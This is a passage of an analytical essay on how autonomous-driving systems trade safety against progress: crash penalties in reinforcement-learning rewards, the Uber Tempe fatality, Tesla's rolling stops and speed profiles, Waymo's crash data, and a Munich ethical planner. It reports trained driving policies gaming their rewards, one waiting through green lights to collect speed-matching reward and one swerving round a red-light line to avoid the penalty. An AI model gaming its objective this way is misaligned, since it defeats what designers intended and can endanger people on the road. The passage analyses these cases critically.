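Only two rewards passed the preference test. One, by Isele and others (2018), is for crossing intersections. It gives 1 point for arriving, and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. The other, LeTS-Drive (2019), is for driving through crowds. It consists entirely of penalties, and its collision penalty grows with the square of the speed. The table compares them with the two rewards above, using Knox and colleagues' assumptions about speed and trip length.

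| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival | Break-even distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | none |
| Intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 km |

"None" means that driving scores higher than parking even if every trip ends in a crash halfway.

Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported crashes. They based their estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 on that age group's crash risk, multiplied by 37. Under all nine rewards, a car could score higher by driving than by staying parked, even if it crashed more often than the drunk teenagers. Under the strictest reward, LeTS-Drive, this could hold at crash rates up to about 2,000 times theirs.

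That ratio is rough, because LeTS-Drive covers 40-metre trips through crowds at about walking pace, while the human figures cover all kinds of roads. The result also depends on penalising the parked car for two minutes of lost time. Without that penalty, parking would score 0 and beat even a perfect trip, because every trip collects some penalties. But these details would have to change the result by a factor of 2,000 to close the gap.

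More importantly, the test's break-even rate doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars among copies of themselves on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their reward gives 0.25 points for each waypoint, about one every five seconds, and subtracts at most 2.4 points for hitting another vehicle at 50 km/h. Without the smaller terms, the break-even rate is one crash in less than 700 metres. Yet their reward follows the design of Gigaflow, an earlier system that they report drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents.

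A reward function with a small crash penalty can still produce careful driving, because a car can usually avoid a crash while losing almost no progress. The size of the penalty matters when driving carefully means losing much more progress, for example in fog or at a blind junction. In the worked example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash lowers the expected reward by 0.1 points, which ten extra metres of progress would offset.

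Gigaflow's cars also drove those kilometres among copies of themselves. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that planners trained this way, but with two other rewards, caused few collisions in traffic that drove as they did and more in traffic that followed a different driving model. It credits Gigaflow with reducing this problem by varying the reward weights from car to car during training.

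### Why designers keep the penalty low

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. A learning system starts by driving more or less at random and crashes constantly. If the penalty is 10 million points, a beginner that crashes once per kilometre earns 10 points and loses 10 million, while a car that stands still loses none. The system therefore learns to stand still and gets no driving experience from which to improve.

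*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a reward with a constant deduction whose stated purpose is to stop the car standing still. The reward also subtracts 200 points for a collision, which a car at the target speed of 8 metres per second regains in about 25 time steps.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives a car up to 100 points for completing its route. A collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point, because a larger penalty would punish the learner for starting to drive at all. A car that crashes halfway therefore scores 49 and one that stays parked scores 0, so this reward fails the preference test too. The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of the points for the rest of the route. A car that crashes near the start loses almost 100 points and one that crashes near the end loses little more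 than 1, although the person in the other car is hurt just as badly.

The reward worked well for teaching a car to drive. On a standard set of simulated routes, the car reached a driving score of 64, while two earlier planners with more elaborate rewards scored 22 and 7. The score combines progress with deductions for infractions.

Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty that works for a car still learning to drive is wrong for one that drives competently. As the car improves, the penalty has to grow to have the same effect, but how bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting with a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or raising the penalty in stages during training until it reaches its true value. Either way, the car would finish its training under the true penalty. This is a good answer in principle, but they didn't test it, and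 they list a demonstration as future work.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a sum of attributes, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the weights or attributes until they were satisfied. The resulting crash penalty is whatever made one learning algorithm behave acceptably after a certain amount of training. This method doesn't require anyone to ask how many kilometres of driving would justify a crash.

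A reward tuned this way may suit only the conditions in which the team tuned it. For example, Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final car for longer than the trial versions, so the designers can't be sure the weights still have the same effect. Knox and colleagues don't object to changing a reward when designers learn more about what they want by watching the car. Readers would have had trouble checking any of this, because only one of the ten papers fully described the reward, the discounting of later rewards, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. Knox and colleagues got the missing details by writing to the teams.

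In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the designers rewarded a manner of driving as well as its results, a practice called reward shaping. For example, they rewarded a car for staying in the centre of its lane or penalised it for changing lanes. These measures are proxies for good driving, and they can fail in dangerous situations. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

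Jaeger and colleagues trained a car with the reward function of an older planner called Roach and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The car was rewarded for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light, and the simulator's lights stayed red for much longer than they stayed green. By waiting through the green, the car could easily earn more reward by standing still during the next red.

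Researchers have begun to automate the tuning. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used AI models, with some human feedback, to write and compare reward functions for a racing game based on written instructions. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) uses a model to write the reward for driving tasks as code, and rates each reward by how often the trained car completes its task. This is faster than tuning by hand, but it leaves the same gap. If the success rate counts a crash and a late arrival equally as failures, the search will not favour a reward that treats the crash as worse.

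### Putting a price on a crash

Knox and colleagues propose measuring every attribute in money to avoid arbitrary weights. The reward would be the expected change in net profit, added up over everyone the trip affects. Each price is still a weight, but designers can look up some of the prices.

Governments already value preventing a death using a figure called the value of a statistical life, based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The current American figure is $14.2 million, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated March 2026).

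A reward function built on this figure would be much stricter than the published ones. A one-in-a-million chance of killing someone would cost $14.20, so if the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the car should accept a delay of up to 43 minutes to avoid that risk. Under LeTS-Drive, the car should accept a delay of only about a fifth of a second to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone at 50 km/h. Even if only one such collision in ten were fatal, the dollar figure would justify a delay of more than four minutes.

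The price also has a better origin than a tuned weight. A public body sets it by a published method, for decisions about roads and safety rules, and people can object to it on many grounds.

One problem is that the $14.2 million figure measures what people pay to reduce their own risk, whereas a car would use it to decide how much risk to impose on a pedestrian. The figure also comes from choices about very small risks, so it does not mean that someone would accept that sum to die, and it is of little use when a car is about to hit a particular person.

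The value of a statistical life also depends on income. The US Department of Transportation raises its figure as prices and real incomes rise. Its first figure, in 1993, was $2.5 million (Gribbin, 2008, *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*). The figure was $9.1 million in 2012 and has since risen to $14.2 million. The department uses the same figure for rich and poor people in the United States, but a manufacturer that applied its method country by country would probably give its cars a lower crash penalty in poorer countries.

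People dispute even the use of a single figure for everybody. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted a value for children's lives twice as high as that for adults' lives, and withdrew it in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The notice cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for its approach.

Other attributes have no official price. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, time lost in court or prison, and these have no obvious common unit. Progress is also hard to define. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both cover the same share of the distance on average, but the researchers would much rather commute in the second. To express progress in money, a designer would need to put a price on being stranded halfway, which depends on whether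 the passenger was going to the chemist for urgent medicine or for a snack.

### Rewards since 2024

Later reviews found similar practices. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) report in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that most designs add their terms together and that designers set crash penalties by hand. The simplest and most common penalty is the same for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They found only one framework for checking a reward, the set of tests by Knox and colleagues, and some of those tests are hard to carry out by hand in a domain as complex as driving. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes a weighted sum as typical, and *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) also adds up terms for distance, speed, lane position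 and crashes.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, add a risk term that grows as the car gets too close to others, so the car loses points before any collision. Their collision penalty rises with speed, and they don't penalise the car for running out of time, which removes one incentive to crash instead of waiting. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, collision rates were 21 per cent lower on average than with older rewards. The reward is still a weighted sum. They derive most of the weights by ranking the objectives in order of priority, but they tuned the overall weight of a crash by experiment. They gave progress a high priority because the car might learn never to move if progress had too little weight.

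Designs that follow Gigaflow vary the trade-off during training. Each simulated car has its own randomly drawn weights, which the policy receives as an input, so a single policy learns to drive both recklessly and cautiously. In *Pictura* (2026), the weight on collisions ranges from 0 to 3. The designers must still choose fixed weights when they use the policy, but they can change the trade-off without retraining it. Sisask and colleagues used the highest weights from training.

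Even with those maximum weights, the car sometimes ran red lights. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 cases and found that most came from a mismatch between the training and testing simulators, but in about 16 per cent the car had swung into the oncoming lane. The simulator marked a red light as a line across the car's own lane, so a car that drove around the line received no penalty. A larger penalty for crossing the line would have increased the advantage of driving around it.

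*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a separate score for each objective, instead of adding them into one, and compares actions by the objectives' order of priority. In simulation it had fewer collisions than comparable systems trained on one combined reward. A strict ordering could again produce a car that stays stationary, so the system treats two actions as equal on an objective when their scores differ by less than a set tolerance. Someone has to choose that tolerance, as with the rounding in Halder and colleagues' planner.

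## Braking and speed settings in cars on public roads

Driving on public roads involves the same kinds of trade-off as driving in simulation, often set by a braking limit, a waiting time or a driving mode. Investigators obtained both the data and the design rules of a test car that killed a pedestrian, which makes it the best documented example.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo travelling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An experimental driving system fitted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car. An operator employed by the company sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

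The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed this crash sequence from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | not into the car's path |
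| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | none |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle or unknown object, alternating | none, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | none |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | none, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

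The radar detected the pedestrian when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, which left ample room to stop. But the system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the label, so it kept treating her as a new object with no known direction. It assumed that unknown objects stay where they are, and that vehicles and bicycles tend to follow their lane. It could have predicted the crossing from her movement if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label.

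The system planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact. Three tenths of a second later, it could no longer steer around her and detected an emergency.

### One second of waiting

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that builds up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Passengers feel this build-up rate, called jerk, as a jolt. In an emergency the system held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second the system could check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the system didn't warn the operator that the delay had begun. Uber told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that didn't exist.

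After the one-second delay, the car braked up to its limits if that would still avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe. In Tempe the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

Removing the wait alone would have helped little. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second wait began. If it had started braking immediately, by a rough calculation it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because under Uber's jerk limit the brakes needed more than a second to reach the maximum force allowed. Uber later raised that limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With the higher limit and no wait, the impact speed would have been about 20 to 25 mph, which a pedestrian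 is much more likely to survive. The Volvo could brake at 0.92 g on that road, in theory enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres.

Uber's rule also gave no weight to impact speed once the car couldn't avoid a collision within its limits. An objective that penalised harder impacts more would have made the car brake anyway, so in this respect a plausible single objective would have done better than the fixed rule. But by the end of the one-second delay, full permitted braking could have reduced the impact speed by only about 3 mph.

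The smoother ride didn't benefit passengers, since Uber had stopped carrying them in its test cars in November 2017, but it may have benefited drivers behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that happened while Uber's test cars were driving themselves, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These figures don't show how often the test cars had braked needlessly, but they are a reason an engineer might worry about false alarms.

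### The person who was supposed to brake

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. Her eyes were off the road from about six seconds before the crash until one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering and prevent the crash.

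The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails) as contributing causes. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The Board also cited the decision of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian who was killed, to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

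Uber's decisions had made the operator's attention more important. In the autumn of 2017 the company cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It filmed the operators but seldom reviewed the video, although the checks it did make caught 18 people breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

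After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo system on, dropped action suppression, let the car brake to soften a collision and made the software keep a record of an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at its new top testing speed of 25 mph. That is encouraging, but the car that killed Herzberg was travelling well above that speed, at 39 mph on a road with a 45 mph limit.

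The Tempe crash is weak evidence against optimisation, because the NTSB's findings concern fixed rules, poor prediction and an unsupervised employee. Nothing in them suggests that the software gave too little weight to a pedestrian's life when choosing what to do. A larger penalty for hitting pedestrians would not have made it recognise one. Uber did still accept less safety in exchange for fewer false alarms, and the harm fell on Herzberg, who had no say in that decision.

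Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that the trolley problem is the wrong way to approach the ethics of driverless cars. In the trolley problem, a person chooses who will die and knows what each choice will do, whereas a real car makes a series of decisions with incomplete information. Roff thinks we should question the engineers who chose the car's objectives. The Tempe car never had to choose between victims, since slowing down early would have hurt nobody. But decisions about staffing and supervision also mattered there, and engineers don't write those into an objective.

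### A threshold as an exchange rate

A braking threshold implies a weight, just as the insurer's fraud threshold did. Suppose a car brakes whenever the estimated probability *p* that a person is ahead reaches some threshold *t*. Braking when nobody is there has a cost *N*, for a needless stop. Driving on when somebody is there has a cost *M*, for a missed person. The expected cost of braking is (1 − *p*)*N* and the expected cost of driving on is *pM*. They are equal when

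*t* = *N* / (*N* + *M*)

so a designer who minimises expected cost and picks a threshold *t* has valued a missed person at (1 − *t*)/*t* needless stops.

The ratio is also the number of false alarms for every real person among alarms that only just reach the threshold, which is 99 at a threshold of 1 per cent. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that one in 200 needless hard stops injures somebody in a car behind.

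| Threshold | Needless stops per missed person | Injuries from those stops |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.045 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 5 |

A threshold of 10 per cent implies that nine needless stops are as bad as hitting a person, so it is less cautious than it looks. Lowering it further isn't always safer, however. At 0.1 per cent, the car would cause about five injuries in the traffic behind for each additional pedestrian it braked for. That might still be right if the pedestrian would have died and the others would have had sore necks, but a designer who puts safety first still has to weigh the harm to the pedestrian against the harm to the others.

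The formula depends on a sound probability estimate, and the lack of one was the main problem in Tempe. The software used one label at a time and changed it repeatedly. If it had treated those changes as a sign of uncertainty, it might have kept some probability on "person crossing", and a low threshold would then have made it brake. Lowering the threshold achieves little without such an estimate.

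The calculation is slightly different for Uber's one-second wait, because the car gained information while it lost distance. Suppose that one emergency alarm in 20 is real and that waiting a second lets the car rule out all the false ones. Braking at once then causes 19 needless stops for each real emergency. Waiting does less harm overall only if the extra harm from a second's delay in a real emergency is less than the harm from 19 needless stops.

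If an operator takes over in time in 95 per cent of real emergencies, the delay does harm in only one real emergency in 20, and waiting is the worse policy only if that harm is worse than 380 needless stops. If the operator is looking away a third of the time and misses a third of the emergencies, the figure falls to 57. These invented numbers show how Uber's rule could look reasonable if operators were assumed to be attentive, and still be a bad rule with the operators Uber actually had.

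### Recovering the ratio from behaviour

If a company doesn't publish the weights it gives to different harms, an outsider may be able to infer their ratio. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) assumes that the system's threshold is optimal by its designer's standards. The weighted gains and losses from a small change in the threshold must then cancel out, so their sizes before weighting reveal the ratio.

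Suppose a car makes a million decisions about whether to brake, with a person ahead in 1,000 of them. Lowering the threshold slightly would make the car brake for five more people and make 50 more needless stops. If the designer was right, by their own values, to leave the threshold where it was, then missing one person must be about as bad as making ten needless stops. By the formula above, that corresponds to a threshold of roughly 9 per cent.

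Bontempi uses a curve that plots the share of real hazards the system catches against its false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The slope of the curve at the chosen threshold equals the weight given to a false alarm divided by the weight given to a miss, multiplied by the ratio of harmless situations to dangerous ones. In a simulation with 20 agents, each built with a different ratio of these weights, he could reconstruct the ratios from test data.

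Bontempi extends the idea to speed. A simulated car has to cover 250 km in four hours, and driving faster raises the risk of an accident but lowers the risk of being late. Suppose that at the chosen speed, one more kilometre per hour would raise the accident risk by 1 in 100,000 and lower the risk of lateness by 1 in 100. Choosing that speed then implies that an accident is about as bad as 1,000 late arrivals. Among Bontempi's ten simulated speed policies, the aggressive ones greatly increase accident risk for a small improvement in punctuality.

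The method would be useful to a regulator, but it has so far worked only on simulated agents whose thresholds were optimal. Engineers may instead have chosen a round number or left a default in place, as may well have happened with a wait of exactly one second. The calculation would still return a ratio, but the ratio would describe the system's behaviour rather than anyone's considered judgement. Tracing the curve also requires the system's internal scores and enough dangerous situations to measure small changes, and such situations are rare on real roads.

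Bontempi also infers users' values from their acceptance of a car's driving style. He imagines a car trained in the Arizona desert and then used in central Naples, where many more people are on the streets. He argues that an Italian driver who accepts the car's style implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than the American designers intended. This seems too strong, since she may not know how risky the style is. Even if she does, her acceptance reflects only her own values, while the pedestrians of Naples bear much of the risk.

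### Rolling stops

Tesla more openly let its customers trade obedience to traffic law for speed. In October 2020 it added a "rolling stop" feature to the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software. The feature let a car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must halt, at up to 5.6 mph.

Tesla's rolling-stop feature followed a fixed rule with conditions and was not an optimiser. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, lists the conditions. The owner had to have enabled the feature, the car had to be travelling slower than 5.6 mph with good visibility, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.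 If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then agreed to recall 53,822 cars by disabling the feature through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

A full stop is most useful when the software has missed someone, because it gives the car and its driver another moment to notice, for example, a cyclist hidden behind a parked van. A rule that waives the stop whenever the sensors detect nobody removes that protection. Musk has a point that the conditions were quite restrictive and that plenty of human drivers roll through empty junctions, where stopping protects nobody, but the software can only confirm that it hasn't detected anyone, not that the junction is empty. The absence of known crashes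 is only partly reassuring, because the filing doesn't include the number of rolling stops the cars made.

The recall made a full stop a hard constraint again, which adds a few seconds at each junction. But in February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same software, and Fortune (2023) reported that the defects included incomplete stops, driving straight on from turn-only lanes and failing to follow speed limits consistently. Disabling one feature doesn't guarantee lawful driving, because the software may produce the same behaviour in other ways.

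### Faster driving on request

By October 2025 Tesla's software also had a driving profile called Mad Max. Tesla described it as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its Hurry profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Some drivers reported on social media that cars using it exceeded the speed limit. The regulator asked Tesla for information and said that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic law.

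Tesla hasn't made clear whether choosing a profile changes the weights in an objective or just raises a speed limit. From the outside, the effect resembles the earlier speed bump example, in which a passenger in a hurry sets a higher weight on speed. That passenger traded away only her own comfort and money, whereas a driver who chooses the Mad Max profile also trades away the safety of people outside the car. On a five-mile trip, driving at 35 mph instead of 30 saves less than a minute and a half, and a collision at that speed involves 36 per cent more kinetic energy.

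NHTSA had already opened a broader investigation on 7 October 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) covers about 2.88 million cars that have had the software. According to Carrier Management (2025), the evidence consisted of 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. These reports concern FSD in general, so they don't show that the faster profile caused any of the crashes. In December the regulator sent Tesla formal questions about how well the software detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings, and it later gave the company until 23 February 2026 to answer one of them.

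Holding the driver responsible is consistent with the law, but the Tempe crash showed that a safeguard is unreliable when it depends on constant human attention. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not confirmed whether the software was active.

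A driverless car has no driver to hold responsible for speeding. Tesla now runs robotaxis, and in October 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, began considering a petition which alleges that they speed in active school zones. NHTSA estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 cars. The evidence is three videos and four listed incidents, with no crashes or injuries, and UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* stresses that this is not yet a formal investigation. A decision is due around 21 January 2027. If the cars do speed in school zones, they put children at risk, and Tesla either chose that trade-off or failed to prevent it.

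Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Tesla, which is seeking approval in the European Union, has promised that its cars won't exceed the speed limit by more than 10 per cent. This would be a hard constraint set above the legal limit. A car doing 55 km/h in a 50 zone saves about a minute over 10 km and carries 21 per cent more kinetic energy than one doing 50. Some tolerance is defensible, since a car that drives much slower than the traffic around it can cause dangerous overtaking. That argument is weaker outside a school, where traffic should be slow and the likely victims are children, who are small and unpredictable.

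### The costs of caution

Self-driving cars can also be too careful. A car that brakes for shadows is more likely to be hit from behind, and one that stops whenever it is unsure can block a junction or delay an ambulance. If a company counts only the pedestrians its cars hit, it may reduce that number by making the roads worse for everybody else. If a single objective includes all of these harms, the designer at least has to compare them.

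The best evidence that automated driving can reduce harm overall comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025 its researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. They reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Even reductions half as large would be hard to dismiss, and anyone who opposes every automated trade-off on principle would have to explain why that position is worth the additional injuries.

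The comparison comes from Waymo, which sells the rides, and a fair human benchmark is difficult to choose. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter, based on a Reuters investigation, which accused Tesla of using misleading and incomplete figures to promote FSD. That accusation isn't evidence against Waymo's data, but it is a reason to want independent access to both companies' data. Waymo's results also don't show how much optimisation contributed. Its cars have more kinds of sensor than Tesla's and are never drunk or distracted by television, and the company doesn't publish the objective they pursue.

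Waymo has also been adjusting the balance between caution and speed. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its cars had started to drive more assertively, and the company defended the change as necessary in busy traffic. A car that waits too long at a crowded junction isn't much use and can confuse other drivers. In December 2025, Waymo announced a software recall after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. No public evidence shows that the assertive style caused this. But the overall crash rate could be low even if children getting off a bus faced a higher risk, because cars encounter them so rarely in millions of miles of driving that the added risk would barely change the average.

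## Driving software with explicit ethical terms

To account for who bears a risk, a planner has to estimate the risk to each person separately. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that does this. They developed it at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), published the paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 and released the code.

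### How the Munich planner estimates risk

Ten times a second, the planner generates possible paths for the next two seconds. For each path and each detected road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm that person would suffer.

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm is the probability of at least a serious injury, estimated from American crash records. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If a 1,900 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg including the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes 95 per cent of the change and the car 5 per cent. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate injury curve, because the same change in speed hurts them more than it hurts someone inside a vehicle.

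Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age, gender and property damage. They also declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

### One sum with four ethical terms

The planner then scores how each path distributes the risk. Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), reports a survey question that shows how three of the terms can rank the same two options differently. In option A, one person has an 80 per cent chance of suffering harm of 0.6, and a second person is safe. In option B, the first person has a 70 per cent chance of harm of 0.4, and the second has a 20 per cent chance of harm of 1.

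| Term | What it measures | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | average risk per person | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Equal risk | average gap between two people's risks | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Worst-off | greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely | 0.6 | 1 |

The planner multiplies each figure by its weight and adds the results. With equal weights, the options tie. B is the better choice if equality has more weight than the worst-off term, and A is better if it has less.

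The responsibility term reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person helped to cause the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. With a discount of 0.5, the risk to a cyclist who runs a red light would count half as much in the total. The discount must stay below 1, or the cyclist's risk would not count at all. Geisslinger warns that, without safeguards, such a term could even make the car favour actions that endanger the rule-breaker, so he ties its weight to the weight on total risk.

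He leaves the size of the discount open, and a car would probably struggle to set it fairly, because a careless pedestrian and one running from an attacker look much the same on camera. In Tempe, the discount could have applied to Elaine Herzberg because she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the car would then have given up less speed and comfort to protect her.

The planner still minimises one weighted sum, which also includes penalties for slow progress and an uncomfortable ride. A faster trip can therefore offset a small extra risk to a pedestrian, as critics of weighted sums complain.

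A cap on acceptable risk limits these exchanges. The planner must choose a path that keeps everyone's risk below the cap if one exists. In one test, the car overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic, but it stayed behind the scooter when the cap was set at one in ten million. If every path exceeds the cap, the planner ignores speed and comfort and ranks the paths by risk alone.

### When equality makes someone worse off for nothing

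If its weight is high enough, the equality term can make the planner choose a path that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose two people face risks of 0.1 and 0.5, and another path would raise the lower risk to 0.5 and leave the other unchanged. The average risk would rise by 0.2 and the gap would fall by 0.4, so a planner that weights the two terms equally would choose the second path. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

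The same problem arises with any number of people. If the greatest possible harm stays the same, raising the smallest risk improves the score whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk. The 2022 paper's simulations used equal weights, well above that limit, while Geisslinger's dissertation used 0.12 for equality and 0.53 for total risk, which is below it. A designer who picks equal weights because they seem neutral would get a planner that sometimes makes people less safe for no benefit.

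### Who gained and who lost

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which counted only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so they left the responsibility term out of the tests.

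The dissertation adds up the harm from all the simulated collisions. The table separates pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people from the remaining road users, most of whom are in vehicles.

| Planner | Automated car | Unprotected people | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
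| Equal risk only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three terms | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

Most of the improvement came from estimating risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused less than half as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the standard one, because avoiding collisions to protect the car also protects the people it would have hit.

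Compared with the selfish planner, the planner with all three terms reduced harm to unprotected people by 1.91, but raised harm in the automated car by 0.51 and harm to other road users by 1.07. Two thirds of the increase was to other road users, who hadn't chosen to ride in the automated car, although Geisslinger describes the result as a shift of harm from vulnerable people to that car.

The term meant to protect the worst-off did badly when used alone. It produced almost as much harm as ignoring risk, and more than three times as much harm to unprotected people as the total-risk term. Because it ignores probability, it can steer the car away from a very unlikely disaster and towards a much more likely injury that is slightly less severe.

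These results also give little support for combining the terms. Compared with using total risk alone, the combination reduced harm to unprotected people by 0.08 units but increased overall harm by 0.31. Such small differences could be due to chance, because the simulations produced few accidents. In the 2022 paper, the planner with equal weights had lower estimated risks to people outside the car than the selfish planner, but the harm from actual collisions was similar.

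Adding a cap of 1 in 100,000 to the combined planner lowered total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a reduction almost ten times the gap between the combined and selfish planners. With a stricter cap of 1 in a million, total harm was higher, at 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the other traffic, whose movements were fixed, so it could run into a car that slowed down or stopped.

None of this shows how the planner would perform on a road. As of 2023, the university had tested it only in simulation and planned to try it in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023). The risk estimates account for uncertainty about where people will move, but not about whether the sensors have recognised them. The software in Tempe labelled Herzberg a vehicle for part of her crossing. With that label, the Munich planner would have estimated her injuries as if a car body protected her.

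### Which rules are weights and which are prohibitions

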